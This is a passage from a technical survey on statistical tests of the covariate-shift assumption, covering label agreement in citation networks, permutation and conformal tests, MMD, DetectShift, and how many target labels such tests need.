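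The distinction matters more when classes are less balanced. Tai and colleagues also tested their adaptation method on papers from Microsoft Academic Graph, with countries as the domains and 20 classes. The largest class has 52.44% of the French papers and 85.16% of the Russian ones. If votes followed these shares, chance agreement would be 0.45, with the other 19 classes together contributing less than 0.01. Shuffling the Russian labels before a 128-neighbour vote would make the largest class win essentially every time, and chance agreement would rise to at least 0.52 if the French votes followed the French shares. An agreement of 0.70 would then correspond to a kappa of only 0.38. An agreement score from these networks would be comparable with the citation score only if it were reported with its own baseline.

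### The split-half ceiling

The most obvious missing control is easy to run: randomly splitting the Citationv1 papers into two halves, treating one as the source and the other as the target, and computing label agreement as before. Both halves have the same $p(y|x)$ by construction, so any shortfall from 1 comes from near ties and noisy votes. If the halves agreed at 0.72, the reported 0.70 would be about as high as agreement could get, whereas 0.95 would leave a gap of 25 points to explain.

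The sample sizes have to match. Half of DBLPv7 is 2,742 papers, so 128 neighbours make up 4.7% of a half but 2.3% of the full network. Comparing halves with full networks would mix the effect of conditional shift with the effect of wider neighbourhoods.

Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, use the same idea to measure how far apart two input distributions are. Their distance $W$ is, roughly, how far one has to move the points of one sample to turn it into the other. In many dimensions, two samples from the same distribution can look far apart. Chen and Xia therefore split the source sample into $S_1$ and $S_2$ and the target sample into $T_1$ and $T_2$, and estimate the squared distance by the size of

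$$\tfrac12 W(S_1,T_1)^2 + \tfrac12 W(S_2,T_2)^2 - \tfrac12 W(S_1,S_2)^2 - \tfrac12 W(T_1,T_2)^2.$$

The last two terms measure distance that is due to sampling alone.

Chen and Xia do not make this correction for their measure of conditional shift, which pairs nearby source and target cases and averages the differences between their labels. Suppose the label is 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, in both domains. Two paired labels then differ 48% of the time, so the estimate is 0.48 when the true shift is zero. Chen and Xia prove that label noise can only raise the estimate, and that the excess is at most the sum of the square roots of the two domains' irreducible errors (the smallest mean squared error any predictor can reach). In this example the bound is 0.98, which is too loose to help much. Computing the measure between two halves of one domain would show how much of it is noise.

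Tai and colleagues already had a suitable pair of datasets. They made two networks, Pubmed1 and Pubmed2, by randomly dividing one network of 19,717 papers, so the covariate-shift assumption holds trivially. They report no agreement score for this pair, but their method labelled about 89% of its papers correctly in each direction, compared with 76% from Citationv1 to DBLPv7. About 11% of its predictions were therefore wrong even with no shift. The Pubmed figures cannot serve as an upper bound for the citation pair, though, because Pubmed has three classes and a different vocabulary.

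### A ceiling that allows for different inputs

Random halves of one domain share $p(x)$ as well as $p(y|x)$, so their agreement is too high a ceiling for two networks with different input distributions. In the earlier example of smoothing bias, the votes at $x = 0.5$ agreed only 16% of the time although covariate shift held, whereas two random halves of either domain would agree at least half the time at that point. Someone who compared the two figures would wrongly report a conditional shift.

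A tilted split avoids this by giving Citationv1 papers whose titles resemble DBLPv7 titles a higher chance of going into the second group, rather than assigning papers by coin toss. As long as the selection depends only on title words, it changes $p(x)$ but not $p(y|x)$. The two samples then have different input distributions and equal conditionals, so their agreement is a fairer ceiling for the real comparison.

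The selection needs an estimate of the density ratio, which can be made without target labels. If the estimate is bad, the second group will not resemble DBLPv7 closely, but the conditionals will still be equal. The main limitation is overlap, because the selection can only draw on titles that Citationv1 contains.

### Planting a change of known size

A ceiling is the agreement expected when nothing has changed. Knowing how far agreement falls after a change is just as important. One can measure this by splitting one network into two random halves, altering some labels in one half, and recomputing the score.

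How much agreement drops depends on where the altered labels are. Suppose there are two labels and agreement within some region of inputs is $A$. If we swap the labels throughout that region in one half, agreement there becomes $1 - A$. If the region holds 10% of the inputs, overall agreement drops by 8 points when $A$ is 0.9, but doesn't drop when the labels are nearly tied and $A$ is 0.5. Smoothing may also hide a change in a region smaller than a typical neighbourhood.

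Scattered changes are much harder to detect. Let label 1 have probability 0.9 at every input in both halves, and change a random share of the 1s in the second half to 0s. With 128 neighbours, the expected agreement is:

| Share of 1s changed to 0 | New probability of label 1 | Expected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 40% | 0.54 | 0.82 |
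| 50% | 0.45 | 0.13 |

Someone could relabel 30% of the 1s without changing the score. Testing with planted changes like these shows how large a shift must be to be detected, so "we found no shift" can become "we would probably have noticed a reversal on 5% of the inputs, but not a change of 27 percentage points everywhere". The 0.70 for the citation networks comes with no such statement.

### Redrawing labels from a shared model

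The shuffle creates artificial data in which titles are uninformative. We want artificial data in which titles are as informative as they really are, and equally so in both networks. To create it, we fit a single model of $p(y|x)$ to labelled papers from both networks, without using the network as an input. We then leave every title in place, draw a new topic for each paper from the model's probabilities, and recompute the agreement.

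After $M$ redraws, with $A$ the real agreement and $A^{(m)}$ the agreement after redraw $m$, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{m : A^{(m)} \le A\}}{1 + M}.$$

Low agreement is evidence against covariate shift, so the p-value is small when few redraws score as low as the real data. With 999 redraws, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. The DetectShift method in *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics* (Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues, 2023) redraws target labels this way.

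Redrawing the labels leaves the titles in place, so the redrawn data have the same sparse regions and wide neighbourhoods as the real data. Smoothing bias therefore lowers $A^{(m)}$ as well as $A$. Shuffling is an extreme case of redrawing, since a model that ignores the title and always returns the DBLPv7 topic shares would redraw the labels almost exactly as a shuffle does.

The test's main weakness is its model. If the model is overconfident, the redrawn topics are too predictable, the artificial agreement is too high, and the covariate-shift assumption looks false when it is true. If the model is too cautious, the artificial agreement is too low and real violations go unnoticed. *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* (Berrett, Wang and colleagues, 2018) proves that the false-alarm rate exceeds its nominal level by at most the total variation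 distance between the true and fitted joint distributions of all the redrawn values. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The theorem assumes that the model is fitted on separate data.

The "all together" condition is demanding. Suppose two labels each have probability 0.5, but the model assigns one of them 0.51 at every input. The inequality that Berrett and colleagues use then allows the false-alarm rate to rise by up to 14 percentage points with 200 redrawn labels, and by up to 74 with 5,484. These are worst cases, and they expect simple test statistics to do better. Still, a small modelling error is more dangerous in a large sample, because the test has more power to detect it.

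One can also redraw the domain tags, which record the network each paper came from, and leave the topics alone. Under covariate shift, topic and tag are independent given the title, and independence is symmetric, so either can be redrawn. A model of the tags needs no topic labels, so it can learn from every title in both networks, which is useful when target labels are scarce. For a model with $k$ parameters and a test on $n$ cases, Berrett and colleagues calculate that the number of unlabelled cases should be much larger than $nk$. For 400 labelled papers, that means far more than 8,000 titles if the model has 20 parameters, and far more than 2.7 million if it has a separate weight for each of the 6,775 words, so the word lists would need compressing first.

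### Swapping domain tags

Shuffling the domain tags without using the model tests whether the two networks have the same joint distribution, $p_s(x,y) = p_t(x,y)$. The test can therefore reject because the inputs differ.

Suppose 10% of young patients and 40% of old patients have heart disease at both the source and target hospitals, so covariate shift holds. The source's patients are 80% young and the target's are 30% young, so the overall disease rates are 16% and 31%. If we assign patients to the hospitals at random, with equally many in each, both rates come out near 23.5%. The actual gap of 15 points then looks like overwhelming evidence of a difference between the hospitals, even though it comes entirely from their patients' ages.

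We can fix this by swapping tags only between patients of the same age group. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the test is then exactly valid when the variable we hold fixed takes a few distinct values. In the citation networks, titles rarely repeat, so we would have to swap tags between papers with similar titles, which makes the test approximate.

*Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2021) studied swaps within fixed bins of similar inputs and bounded the false-alarm rate under smoothness assumptions. A newer paper with the same main title, by Chen, Hore and Barber (2026), *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, allows bins that depend on the data, including bins of just two cases. The bins may depend only on the inputs, so one should not look at topics or networks when pairing up the papers. For pairs $(i,j)$, the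 excess false-alarm rate is at most

$$4 \sum_{\text{pairs}} d\big(p(D|x_i),\,p(D|x_j)\big)\; d\big(p(y|x_i),\,p(y|x_j)\big),$$

where $D$ is the domain tag and $d$ is total variation distance. The two distances are multiplied, so a pair adds nothing to the bound if its members have the same topic probabilities or the same chance of coming from the source. It is enough for one of the two to vary slowly with the title.

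However, the bound adds up over pairs. If both distances are 0.01 in every pair, the excess is at most 8 percentage points with 200 pairs. With the 7,209 pairs that the two citation networks would supply, the bound exceeds 100% and is uninformative. Chen and colleagues have a tighter bound for statistics that are sums over bins, but label agreement is not one of these. Label agreement does not quite meet the conditions of the first bound either, because that bound requires the statistic to stay the same when two paired papers exchange both tag and topic. Giving both papers in a pair the same word list would satisfy that condition.

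Berrett and colleagues correct the swaps instead of restricting them. Let $e_i$ be the probability that a paper with title $x_i$ comes from the source. If paper $i$ is from the source and paper $j$ from the target, the correct odds of swapping their tags are

$$\frac{(1-e_i)\,e_j}{e_i\,(1-e_j)}.$$

When $e_i = e_j$, swapping half the time is correct. When $e_i$ is 0.9 and $e_j$ is 0.2, the swap should happen less than 3% of the time, but free swapping still makes it happen half the time. Swapping among close neighbours approximately works because similar titles usually have similar values of $e$.

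### How uncertain the agreement score is

The naive standard error of about 0.004 assumes that the 14,419 comparisons are independent, but DBLPv7 contains at most 42 non-overlapping neighbourhoods of 128 papers. If the score rested on 42 independent comparisons, its standard error would be 0.07. This estimate is crude and probably too pessimistic, because a vote hardly varies where one topic is far ahead. The true standard error is likely between the two figures.

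This doesn't affect the comparison with 0.22, which is almost seven standard errors away even using the pessimistic figure, but it matters a great deal for the comparison with a ceiling, which might be only five points away.

Links between papers add to the problem because a paper and the papers it cites often share a topic for reasons their titles don't reveal, so their labels carry less information than the same number of unrelated labels. Tai and colleagues prove a bound on target error that depends on these links. If the source network were a grid, one term in the bound would shrink like $N^{-1/4}$ instead of the usual $N^{-1/2}$. For the 8,935 papers in Citationv1, that is about 0.10 instead of 0.01, ignoring constants. A tree would keep the usual rate. Citationv1 is neither a grid nor a tree, and the bound applies to a classifier's error, not to the standard error of label agreement,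 so this only illustrates how much links can matter.

Shuffling or redrawing labels one paper at a time destroys this dependence, so the artificial scores vary too little and the p-values are too small. Berrett and colleagues note the same problem in network experiments, where reassigning treatments uniformly at random can give invalid p-values.

A better standard error comes from leaving out whole groups of linked papers. Divide the papers into $g$ groups of similar size with few links between them, and compute the agreement $A_{(j)}$ with group $j$ removed. With $\bar A$ as the average of these scores, the jackknife estimate is

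$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{g-1}{g}\sum_{j=1}^{g}\big(A_{(j)} - \bar A\big)^2}.$$

### A corrected procedure

The following version needs topic labels from both networks and only modest computing power.

1. Remove papers that appear in both networks. Choose the distance, the tie-breaking rule and several values of $k$ before looking at any agreement score, and never let a paper vote on itself.
2. Use the DBLPv7 titles as inputs in every comparison. Drop titles whose nearest Citationv1 papers are unusually far away, since the networks do not overlap there, and report how many were dropped.
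3. Draw 1,000 papers from each network and compute the agreement between them. With groups of this size, 25 neighbours are about the same share of the papers as 128 were of DBLPv7. Record the topic shares among the neighbours as well as the winning topic.
4. Repeat step 3 with two random groups of 1,000 from Citationv1, and then with one random group and one tilted towards DBLPv7. The groups in each pair should have no papers in common. These are the ordinary ceiling and the fairer one.
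5. Shuffle the target labels many times and report the average agreement, together with $\sum_c a_c b_c$ for the real votes.
6. Alter labels in the tilted group, first by reversing a region and then by scattering changes, and increase the size of the change until the score falls clearly below its range in step 4.
7. Fit a shared model of $p(y|x)$ to papers outside the test groups. Check on further papers that topics to which it gives a 70% probability turn out to be correct about 70% of the time. Then redraw the labels 999 times and compute the p-value.
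8. Compute the jackknife standard error for the difference between the real agreement and the tilted ceiling.

If the real score is close to the tilted ceiling, covariate shift is a reasonable working assumption, though there could still be changes too small for step 6 to detect. If the real score is well below both the tilted ceiling and the redrawn scores, the next step is to read the titles where the two votes differ and see whether they have anything in common.

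## Formal tests that two conditional distributions are equal

Conditional two-sample tests take the covariate-shift assumption as their null hypothesis and allow $p_s(x)$ and $p_t(x)$ to differ. Unlike the label-agreement check, they come with a guarantee about false alarms, but it always requires further assumptions about the data. A theorem shows that such assumptions are necessary.

### Why no test works for every pair of distributions

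Lee and colleagues' theorem concerns continuous inputs and labels. If a test has a false-alarm rate of at most 5% for every pair of distributions with equal conditionals, then it also rejects at most 5% of the time for every pair with different conditionals, regardless of the size of the difference or the number of cases. The same holds for any other false-alarm rate.

For example, suppose the label is whether a patient has a certain disease, and patients' ages are spread evenly over the same range at two hospitals. At every age, 10% of patients have the disease at the source hospital and 40% at the target. The conditional distributions of the label given age differ, so a good test should reject the hypothesis that they are equal.

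Suppose the age range is divided into a trillion equal slivers, and a coin toss decides which half of each sliver is the "ill half". At a second pair of hospitals, everyone whose exact age falls in an ill half is ill, and everyone else is well. The same rule applies at both hospitals, so covariate shift holds. The source draws 10% of its patients from ill halves and the target draws 40%, with ages otherwise spread evenly.

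With 4,000 patients, the chance that any two share a sliver is less than 1 in 100,000. If no two do, the data contain no information about how the coins fell, and averaged over the coin tosses, the data from the second pair of hospitals have exactly the same distribution as the data from the first. A test that raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time for every outcome of the coins can therefore reject at most 5.001% of the time for the first pair, where rejecting is correct. Making the slivers thinner brings this limit as close to 5% as we like.

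Lee and colleagues take the hard part of their proof from Shah and Peters, who showed in 2020 that the same limit applies to tests of conditional independence. That result assumes that each case's domain is random, whereas a two-sample test has fixed sample sizes, say 1,000 and 200. Lee and colleagues therefore draw a very large number of cases with random domains and pass the first 1,000 source cases and the first 200 target cases to the two-sample test. In the rare event that there are too few of either, they accept the null hypothesis. This procedure turns any two-sample test into a test of conditional independence, so Shah and Peters's limit applies to it.

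A useful test therefore has to give up its false-alarm guarantee for some distributions, preferably ones that nobody expects to meet. One option is to assume that $p(y|x)$ changes gradually with $x$, which rules out the slivers. Another is to assume that the data suffice to estimate the density ratio well. In the sliver example, the ratio $p_t(x)/p_s(x)$ is never more than 4, but it jumps between 4 and 2/3 within each sliver, so no method could learn it from 4,000 patients. (If inputs take only a few values, such as age groups, the theorem does not apply.)

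### Ranking target cases among source cases

Hu and Lei base their test on conformal prediction, a family of methods that judge a new case by its rank among old ones. The test has four steps:

1. Set aside part of both labelled samples for fitting. On this part, train one classifier to tell source from target by the input alone, and another to do so by the input and the label together. The first gives the density ratio $g(x) = p_t(x)/p_s(x)$. Combining the two gives $V(x,y) = p_s(y|x)/p_t(y|x)$, which is above 1 when the label is more usual for that input in the source.
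2. From the remaining data, take $K$ target cases and give each one its own batch of $m$ source cases.
3. Compute $V$ for all $m+1$ cases in a batch and find the weighted rank of the target case, which has the index 0:
$$U = \sum_{i:\,V_i < V_0} w_i + \zeta \sum_{i:\,V_i = V_0} w_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{g(x_i)}{\sum_j g(x_j)}.$$
Here $\zeta$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and the second sum includes the target case itself.
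4. Average the $K$ ranks to get $\bar U$, and reject at the 5% level if $\sqrt{12K}\,(1/2 - \bar U)$ exceeds 1.645.

If a classifier is trained on equal numbers of cases from each domain, its odds that an input came from the target estimate the target-to-source density ratio at that input. For example, a predicted probability of 80% gives an estimated ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4.

The ranks work because, under covariate shift, only the inputs carry information about the domain. If the $m+1$ cases of one batch are in random order and the target case is unmarked, case $i$ is the target case with probability $w_i$, so $U$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the conditionals differ, target cases tend to have labels that are less common in the source, so $V_0$ tends to be low and $U$ averages less than 1/2. With $K = 38$, the test rejects when the average $U$ is below about 0.42.

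The false-alarm guarantee depends only on $g$, so a bad estimate of $V$ reduces the test's power but does not cause false alarms. This is useful when target labels are scarce, because $g$ involves no labels and unlabelled target inputs can help to estimate it.

Hu and Lei simulated the test with five inputs. In their model A, the label is a linear function of the inputs plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the alternative adds 0.5 to every target label. Model B is nonlinear with heavier-tailed noise, and the alternative adds 1. With batches of 50 source cases and a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, the rejection rates were as follows:

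| Labelled target cases | Labelled source cases | Power, model A (logistic regression) | Power, model B (neural network) | False alarms, model A (random forest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2,062 | 75% | 28% | 22% |
| 500 | 4,469 | 98% | 80% | 42% |
| 1,000 | 8,105 | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| 5,000 | 33,812 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The false-alarm rates in the last column are worryingly high, especially since random forests are a popular classifier. The random forest estimated the density ratio badly here, and more data raised the false-alarm rate further because the test became more sensitive to the error. When Hu and Lei gave the same test the true density ratio, the rate returned to about 5%. Logistic regression and the neural network kept it between 5% and 8% in the settings shown.

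Hu and Lei also applied the test to 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. In one trial, they used the measurements with the fastest airflow as the target and then dropped airflow speed from the inputs. The median p-value over 1,000 random splits of the data was at most 0.003 with logistic regression and at least 0.29 with a neural network. They trusted the network more because it was better at telling the domains apart by their inputs. But airflow speed affects noise, so dropping it probably changes $p(y|x)$, as dropping age did in the hospital example, and the test with the network may have missed a real difference.

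Different random splits of the same data can give different p-values. Hu and Lei address this by repeating the test many times and doubling the median p-value, which gives a valid but conservative result.

### Reweighting one sample to match the other

Lee and colleagues describe a more general way to use density ratios. With $r(x) = p_s(x)/p_t(x)$, covariate shift holds exactly when

$$p_s(x,y) = r(x)\,p_t(x,y).$$

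So one can weight the target cases by $r$ and then apply an ordinary test of whether two joint distributions are equal.

In the two-hospital example from the discussion of swapped domain tags, 16% of source patients and 31% of target patients are ill. The rates differ only because 20% of source patients are old, compared with 70% of target patients. Weighting each young target patient by 0.8/0.3 and each old one by 0.2/0.7 lowers the target's rate to 16%, matching the source's. With exact weights, any remaining gap would be due to a conditional shift.

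The ordinary test can use a classifier trained to distinguish the source cases from the weighted target cases, given both input and label. Under the null hypothesis, its weighted accuracy is 50%. The best possible classifier has an accuracy of $(1+d)/2$, where $d$ is the total variation distance between the two joint distributions, so in principle this test can detect any difference.

Another choice is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares average similarities. Let $k$ be a similarity score that is 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as they become more different. For source cases $a, a'$ and target cases $b, b'$, each a pair of input and label,

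$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[r(b)\,r(b')\,k(b,b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[r(b)\,k(a,b)].$$

If the source and the reweighted target have the same distribution, cases from different domains are as similar on average as cases from the same domain, and the expression is zero. For suitable $k$, it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The full test uses every pair of cases and needs a bootstrap to find its rejection threshold. A block-wise version compares cases only within small blocks, so it is faster and can take its threshold from the normal distribution.

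Both kinds of test need the ratio $r$, which Lee and colleagues estimate on separate data. In their experiments, they use 80% of the cases to estimate $r$ and 20% for the comparison, rotating the roles so that every case is used for both.

### Testing whether the label depends on the domain

Covariate shift is equivalent to $Y \perp\!\!\!\perp D \mid X$, so any test of conditional independence can in principle check it. But these tests assume that each case's domain is random, whereas here the number of cases from each domain is fixed. Lee and colleagues solve this by drawing the number of source cases from a binomial distribution and discarding the surplus. With 1,000 cases from each domain, the procedure keeps 1,853 of the 2,000, or 1,954 with a more exact calculation.

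The discarding step can greatly change a test's false-alarm rate. In one simulation by Lee and colleagues, RCIT, a fast kernel test, raised a false alarm 50% of the time without the step and 4.8% of the time with it. But for another test, which compares how well random forests predict the label with and without the domain as an input, the step increased the false-alarm rate from 4% to 28%. It therefore makes sense to try any such test first on data where covariate shift certainly holds, such as a tilted split of the source data.

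The generalised covariance measure of Shah and Peters is the easiest of these tests to understand. Fit one regression that predicts the label from the input, and another that predicts the domain from the input, with $D = 1$ for the target and 0 for the source. For each case, multiply the two prediction errors, then average the products over all cases. If $e(x)$ is the probability that a case with input $x$ comes from the target, the expected product at $x$ is

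$$e(x)\,\big(1-e(x)\big)\,\big(\mathbb{E}_t[y|x] - \mathbb{E}_s[y|x]\big).$$

Under covariate shift this is zero for every $x$, so an average far from zero is evidence of conditional shift. The factor $e(1-e)$ gives the most weight to inputs that are about equally common in both samples, so the test relies on the region where the samples overlap and never divides by a small density.

The average can also be zero when the conditionals differ. In one of Lee and colleagues' simulations, the variance of the label given the input was 100 in one group and between 10 and 20 in the other, and one input affected the label in the first group only. The difference in variance doesn't affect the mean, and the difference in means cancels out because it is positive for some inputs and negative for others. With 2,000 cases, the generalised covariance measure rejected equality 4% of the time and RCIT 98%.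 For a yes/no label, the mean determines the whole distribution, so only cancellation can hide a difference. For example, the measure could miss a disease becoming more common among the young and less common among the old.

Zhu and Zhao (2026), in *Testing Homogeneity of Conditional Distributions*, also multiply two prediction errors but avoid both problems. They use flow matching, a technique from generative modelling that trains networks to turn random noise into realistic data. For each case $(x,y)$, they draw a random noise value $z_0$ and a random time $t$ between 0 and 1. The point $z_t = (1-t)z_0 + ty$ lies on the straight line from the noise to the label. They then train a neural network to predict the direction $y - z_0$ from $t$, $z_t$ and $x$.

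Under regularity conditions, Zhu and Zhao prove that the two domains have the same $p(y|x)$ exactly when the best possible predictions of this direction are the same in both. They train one network on the pooled data to predict the direction and another to predict the domain, then multiply the two prediction errors. They use a kernel to test whether these products average to zero everywhere, so that positive and negative differences cannot cancel. The false-alarm guarantee requires the product of the two networks' estimation errors to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, so one network's error can shrink slowly if the other's shrinks quickly.

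With 2,000 labelled cases per domain and five inputs, the flow-matching test detected a rise of 0.2 noise standard deviations 65% of the time, compared with 45% for Hu and Lei's test with logistic regression. When the means were equal but the target's noise had twice the standard deviation, the flow-matching test detected the difference 100% of the time and Hu and Lei's test 6%. Logistic regression without squared terms cannot detect a change in spread because it can only learn that higher labels suggest one domain and lower labels the other. With 100 inputs in the same kind of simulation, Hu and Lei's test raised a false alarm 47% of the time, compared with 6% for the flow-matching test.

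Zhu and Zhao also compared two groups of HIV patients, 532 on one drug and 522 on a combination of two. The inputs were age, weight and two immune-cell counts before treatment, and the labels were the same two counts about 20 weeks later. The test gave a p-value of 0.002. A difference was expected because the groups received different treatments, so this is a useful check that the test can detect one in real data of moderate size.

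Yan and colleagues avoid density ratios by using kernel smoothing to compare the labels of cases with similar inputs. Lee and colleagues found Yan's tests competitive but slow, taking more than five minutes for 2,000 cases compared with about 0.2 seconds for RCIT. Chatterjee and colleagues' kernel test uses nearest neighbours but requires paired data, in which each input has one label from each domain, so it cannot compare two hospitals with different patients. The test would suit papers that appear in two citation networks, if different people had assigned the topics in each network.

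### How much the tests lose when the inputs differ a lot

Lee and colleagues compared most of these tests in simulations with ten inputs. In scenario 1, the label is a linear function of four inputs plus heavy-tailed noise, and the alternative adds 0.5 to every target label. In the "unbounded" setting, the inputs have normal distributions whose means differ by 1 in each of four inputs, so the density ratio has no upper limit. In the "bounded" setting, they cut all inputs off at −0.5 and 0.5. These are the rejection rates at $n = 2{,}000$, which apparently counts both samples together:

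| Test | False alarms, unbounded | Power, unbounded | Power, bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block-wise MMD | 1.0% | 1.2% | 98.4% |
| Full MMD | 7.0% | 9.4% | 100.0% |
| Weighted classifier | 2.4% | 8.8% | 99.0% |
| Hu and Lei's rank test | 3.0% | 68.8% | 99.6% |
| Chen and Lei's rank test | 6.0% | 67.4% | 99.4% |
| Generalised covariance measure | 4.4% | 70.2% | 93.0% |
| RCIT | 4.8% | 61.0% | 96.2% |
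| Yan and colleagues' conditional MMD | 5.6% | 49.0% | 100.0% |

Chen and Lei add a correction to Hu and Lei's test that makes it less sensitive to errors in the estimated ratios.

In the unbounded setting, the block-wise MMD test rejects a false null hypothesis hardly more often than a true one. Lee and colleagues say this is because an unbounded ratio is harder to estimate. But cutting off the inputs also brings the two domains closer together, reducing the difference in means of the four shifted inputs from 1 to about 0.08. Comparing the bounded and unbounded settings therefore does not isolate the effect of the bound.

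The average squared weight, $\mathbb{E}_t[r(x)^2]$, describes the problem better. By a common rule of thumb, $n$ weighted cases carry about as much information as $n/\mathbb{E}_t[r^2]$ unweighted ones. For the normal distributions in the unbounded setting, $\mathbb{E}_t[r^2] = e^4$, or about 55, so 1,000 target cases are equivalent to about 18 unweighted ones. In the bounded setting it is about 1.4, and 1,000 cases are equivalent to about 730. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) proves that the error of weighted distribution curves shrinks at the usual rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$ if and only if the average squared weight is finite, regardless of the largest possible weight.

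Hu and Lei's test probably copes better with enormous density ratios because its weights add up to 1 within each batch. Such a ratio can distort one of the $K$ ranks but can't dominate their average. The MMD formula instead multiplies the weights of two target cases together.

Since $r$ depends only on inputs, we can estimate the average squared weight before buying any target labels. If it is 50, a test that relies on reweighting is unlikely to be worth the cost of the labels.

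### DetectShift: dividing the total shift into two parts

DetectShift, the method of Maia Polo and colleagues, measures how large each kind of shift is as well as testing for it. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(p_t/p_s)$ over the target. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Because a joint density is the product of $p(x)$ and $p(y|x)$, its logarithm is a sum, and so

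$$\text{KL}(X,Y) = \text{KL}(X) + \text{KL}(Y|X).$$

The last term is the conditional shift, averaged over the target's inputs. It is zero exactly when the covariate-shift assumption holds for those inputs.

The procedure trains the same two classifiers as Hu and Lei's test, one on the input alone and one on the input and label. It converts their odds to density ratios and averages the log ratios over held-out target cases. The averages estimate $\text{KL}(X)$ and $\text{KL}(X,Y)$, and subtracting the first from the second gives an estimate of $\text{KL}(Y|X)$.

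This subtraction is sensitive to estimation error, as the two hospitals show. The difference in age alone gives $\text{KL}(X) = 0.583$. If 60% of old patients at the target were ill instead of 40%, a large change clinically, $\text{KL}(Y|X)$ would be only 0.057. The conditional shift is therefore estimated as a small difference between two much larger numbers, each with its own error.

For the p-value, DetectShift redraws the labels of the target test cases from a fitted model of $p(y|x)$ and counts how often the resulting $\text{KL}(Y|X)$ is at least as large as the real one. If the test should raise a false alarm with probability $\alpha$, the actual probability is at most

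$$\alpha + \mathbb{E}\big[d(\bar Q, \bar P)\big],$$

where $d$ is total variation distance, $\bar Q$ is the fitted distribution of all the test labels together, and $\bar P$ is their true distribution. This is the bound for redrawn labels from the previous section, so the guarantee is only as good as the fitted model.

In simulations, DetectShift had clearly more power against conditional shift than several rival tests. For this comparison, Maia Polo and colleagues redrew the labels from the true $p(y|x)$, which is unknown in practice. The power figures are therefore a fair comparison of the tests, but they don't show how DetectShift performs with an imperfect model of $p(y|x)$.

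One experiment with real images used MNIST as the source and blends of MNIST with USPS, another collection of handwritten digits, as the targets. The share of USPS images rose in steps from 0% to 50%. Each blend had 3,100 images, 310 of them for testing. DetectShift quickly found a change in the images but no clear change in $p(y|x)$. Maia Polo and colleagues then reweighted the MNIST images to resemble each blend, and a classifier trained with these weights did better on the blends than one trained without them.

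The result is plausible, since an image of a 7 is labelled 7 in both collections, but the test could hardly have given a different one. At least half of each target is MNIST, for which $p(y|x)$ equals the source's by construction. The other images come from USPS. Where a classifier can already recognise them as USPS from the pixels, the label adds no information about the domain, so the two KL estimates are almost equal there, whatever the labels are. Swapping the labels of all the 3s and 8s in USPS might have barely changed the estimate of $\text{KL}(Y|X)$.

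In a second experiment, Maia Polo and colleagues introduced a known shift. They took two sets of photographs and a set of product reviews, with 30,000 examples each, and divided each set into source and target so that some classes were more common in the source and others in the target. This label shift changes $p(y|x)$ for ambiguous examples, but not for those whose class is obvious. In the strongest version, 30% of one class went to the source and 70% to the target, with the reverse for another class. An image equally likely to belong to either class in the original data would then have a 30% chance of belonging to the first class in the source and 70% in the target.

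With 3,000 examples for testing, DetectShift detected the change in $p(y|x)$ at many of the shift strengths tried, and correctly found no change in $p(x|y)$. The other conditional tests missed the change in $p(y|x)$. This experiment is better evidence for the method than the digits experiment, because the right answer was known and a test could fail to find it.

The third application used credit records of Brazilian consumers from August 2019 to May 2020, with 20,000 people per month, 4,000 of them for testing. The label was whether a person would be 30 days late with a payment in the next three months, and the five inputs included the number of active contracts. The distribution of the inputs drifted from the beginning. From February 2020, when the labels began to cover the first months of the pandemic, a larger share of the total shift came from changes in the labels, including changes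 in $p(y|x)$. Maia Polo and colleagues suspect that longer payment periods and lower interest rates were responsible. If so, the new loan terms changed how likely people with the same records were to pay late, and reweighting old records would not have corrected for this.

### How many labelled target cases a test needs

None of these papers gives a minimum sample size, which depends on the problem, but a simple calculation gives a lower limit. Suppose that 10% of source patients and 15% of target patients are ill, whatever their other characteristics, and that we know the source rate exactly. Even the simplest test, which only counts the ill, needs about 250 target labels to detect the rise with 80% power at a 5% false-alarm rate. It needs about 1,500 if the target rate is 12%. If a rise from 10% to 15% affects only a tenth of the patients, it needs about 2,500, even if we know which tenth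 to look at.

The simulations are roughly consistent with this. In Hu and Lei's easier model, their test detected a shift of half a noise standard deviation 75% of the time with 200 target labels and almost always with 500, using about ten times as many source labels. In their harder model, detection took between 500 and 1,000 target labels. Zhu and Zhao's test missed a shift of 0.2 standard deviations about a third of the time even with 2,000 labels from each domain. When the inputs differed between domains as much as in Lee and colleagues' unbounded setting, none of the tests in the table detected a shift much more than 70% of the time.

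A few hundred target labels are therefore enough to detect a large, widespread change when there are few input variables and good overlap. Smaller changes realistically require a thousand or more. With only 50 labels, these tests are almost useless, and it would be better to have an expert read the cases.

### What a rejection and a non-rejection mean

A test may reject because the conditionals differ or because it estimated a density ratio or a label model badly, as the random forests did. Running the same test on a tilted split of the source helps to distinguish these causes, because every rejection there is a false alarm. Even a correct rejection does not show that the difference is large, since with enough data a test will reject for a difference too small to matter.

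A non-rejection is harder to use because the null hypothesis is what the analyst hopes to show. It is better to report a confidence interval for the difference. In the hospital example, one could compare the source's disease rate with the reweighted rate of the target. "The difference is 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from −5 to 7" shows that a rise of 6 points is still possible, while "p = 0.7" does not show this. Opposite changes among the young and the old can cancel in the overall rate, so it makes sense to compute an interval for each group as well.

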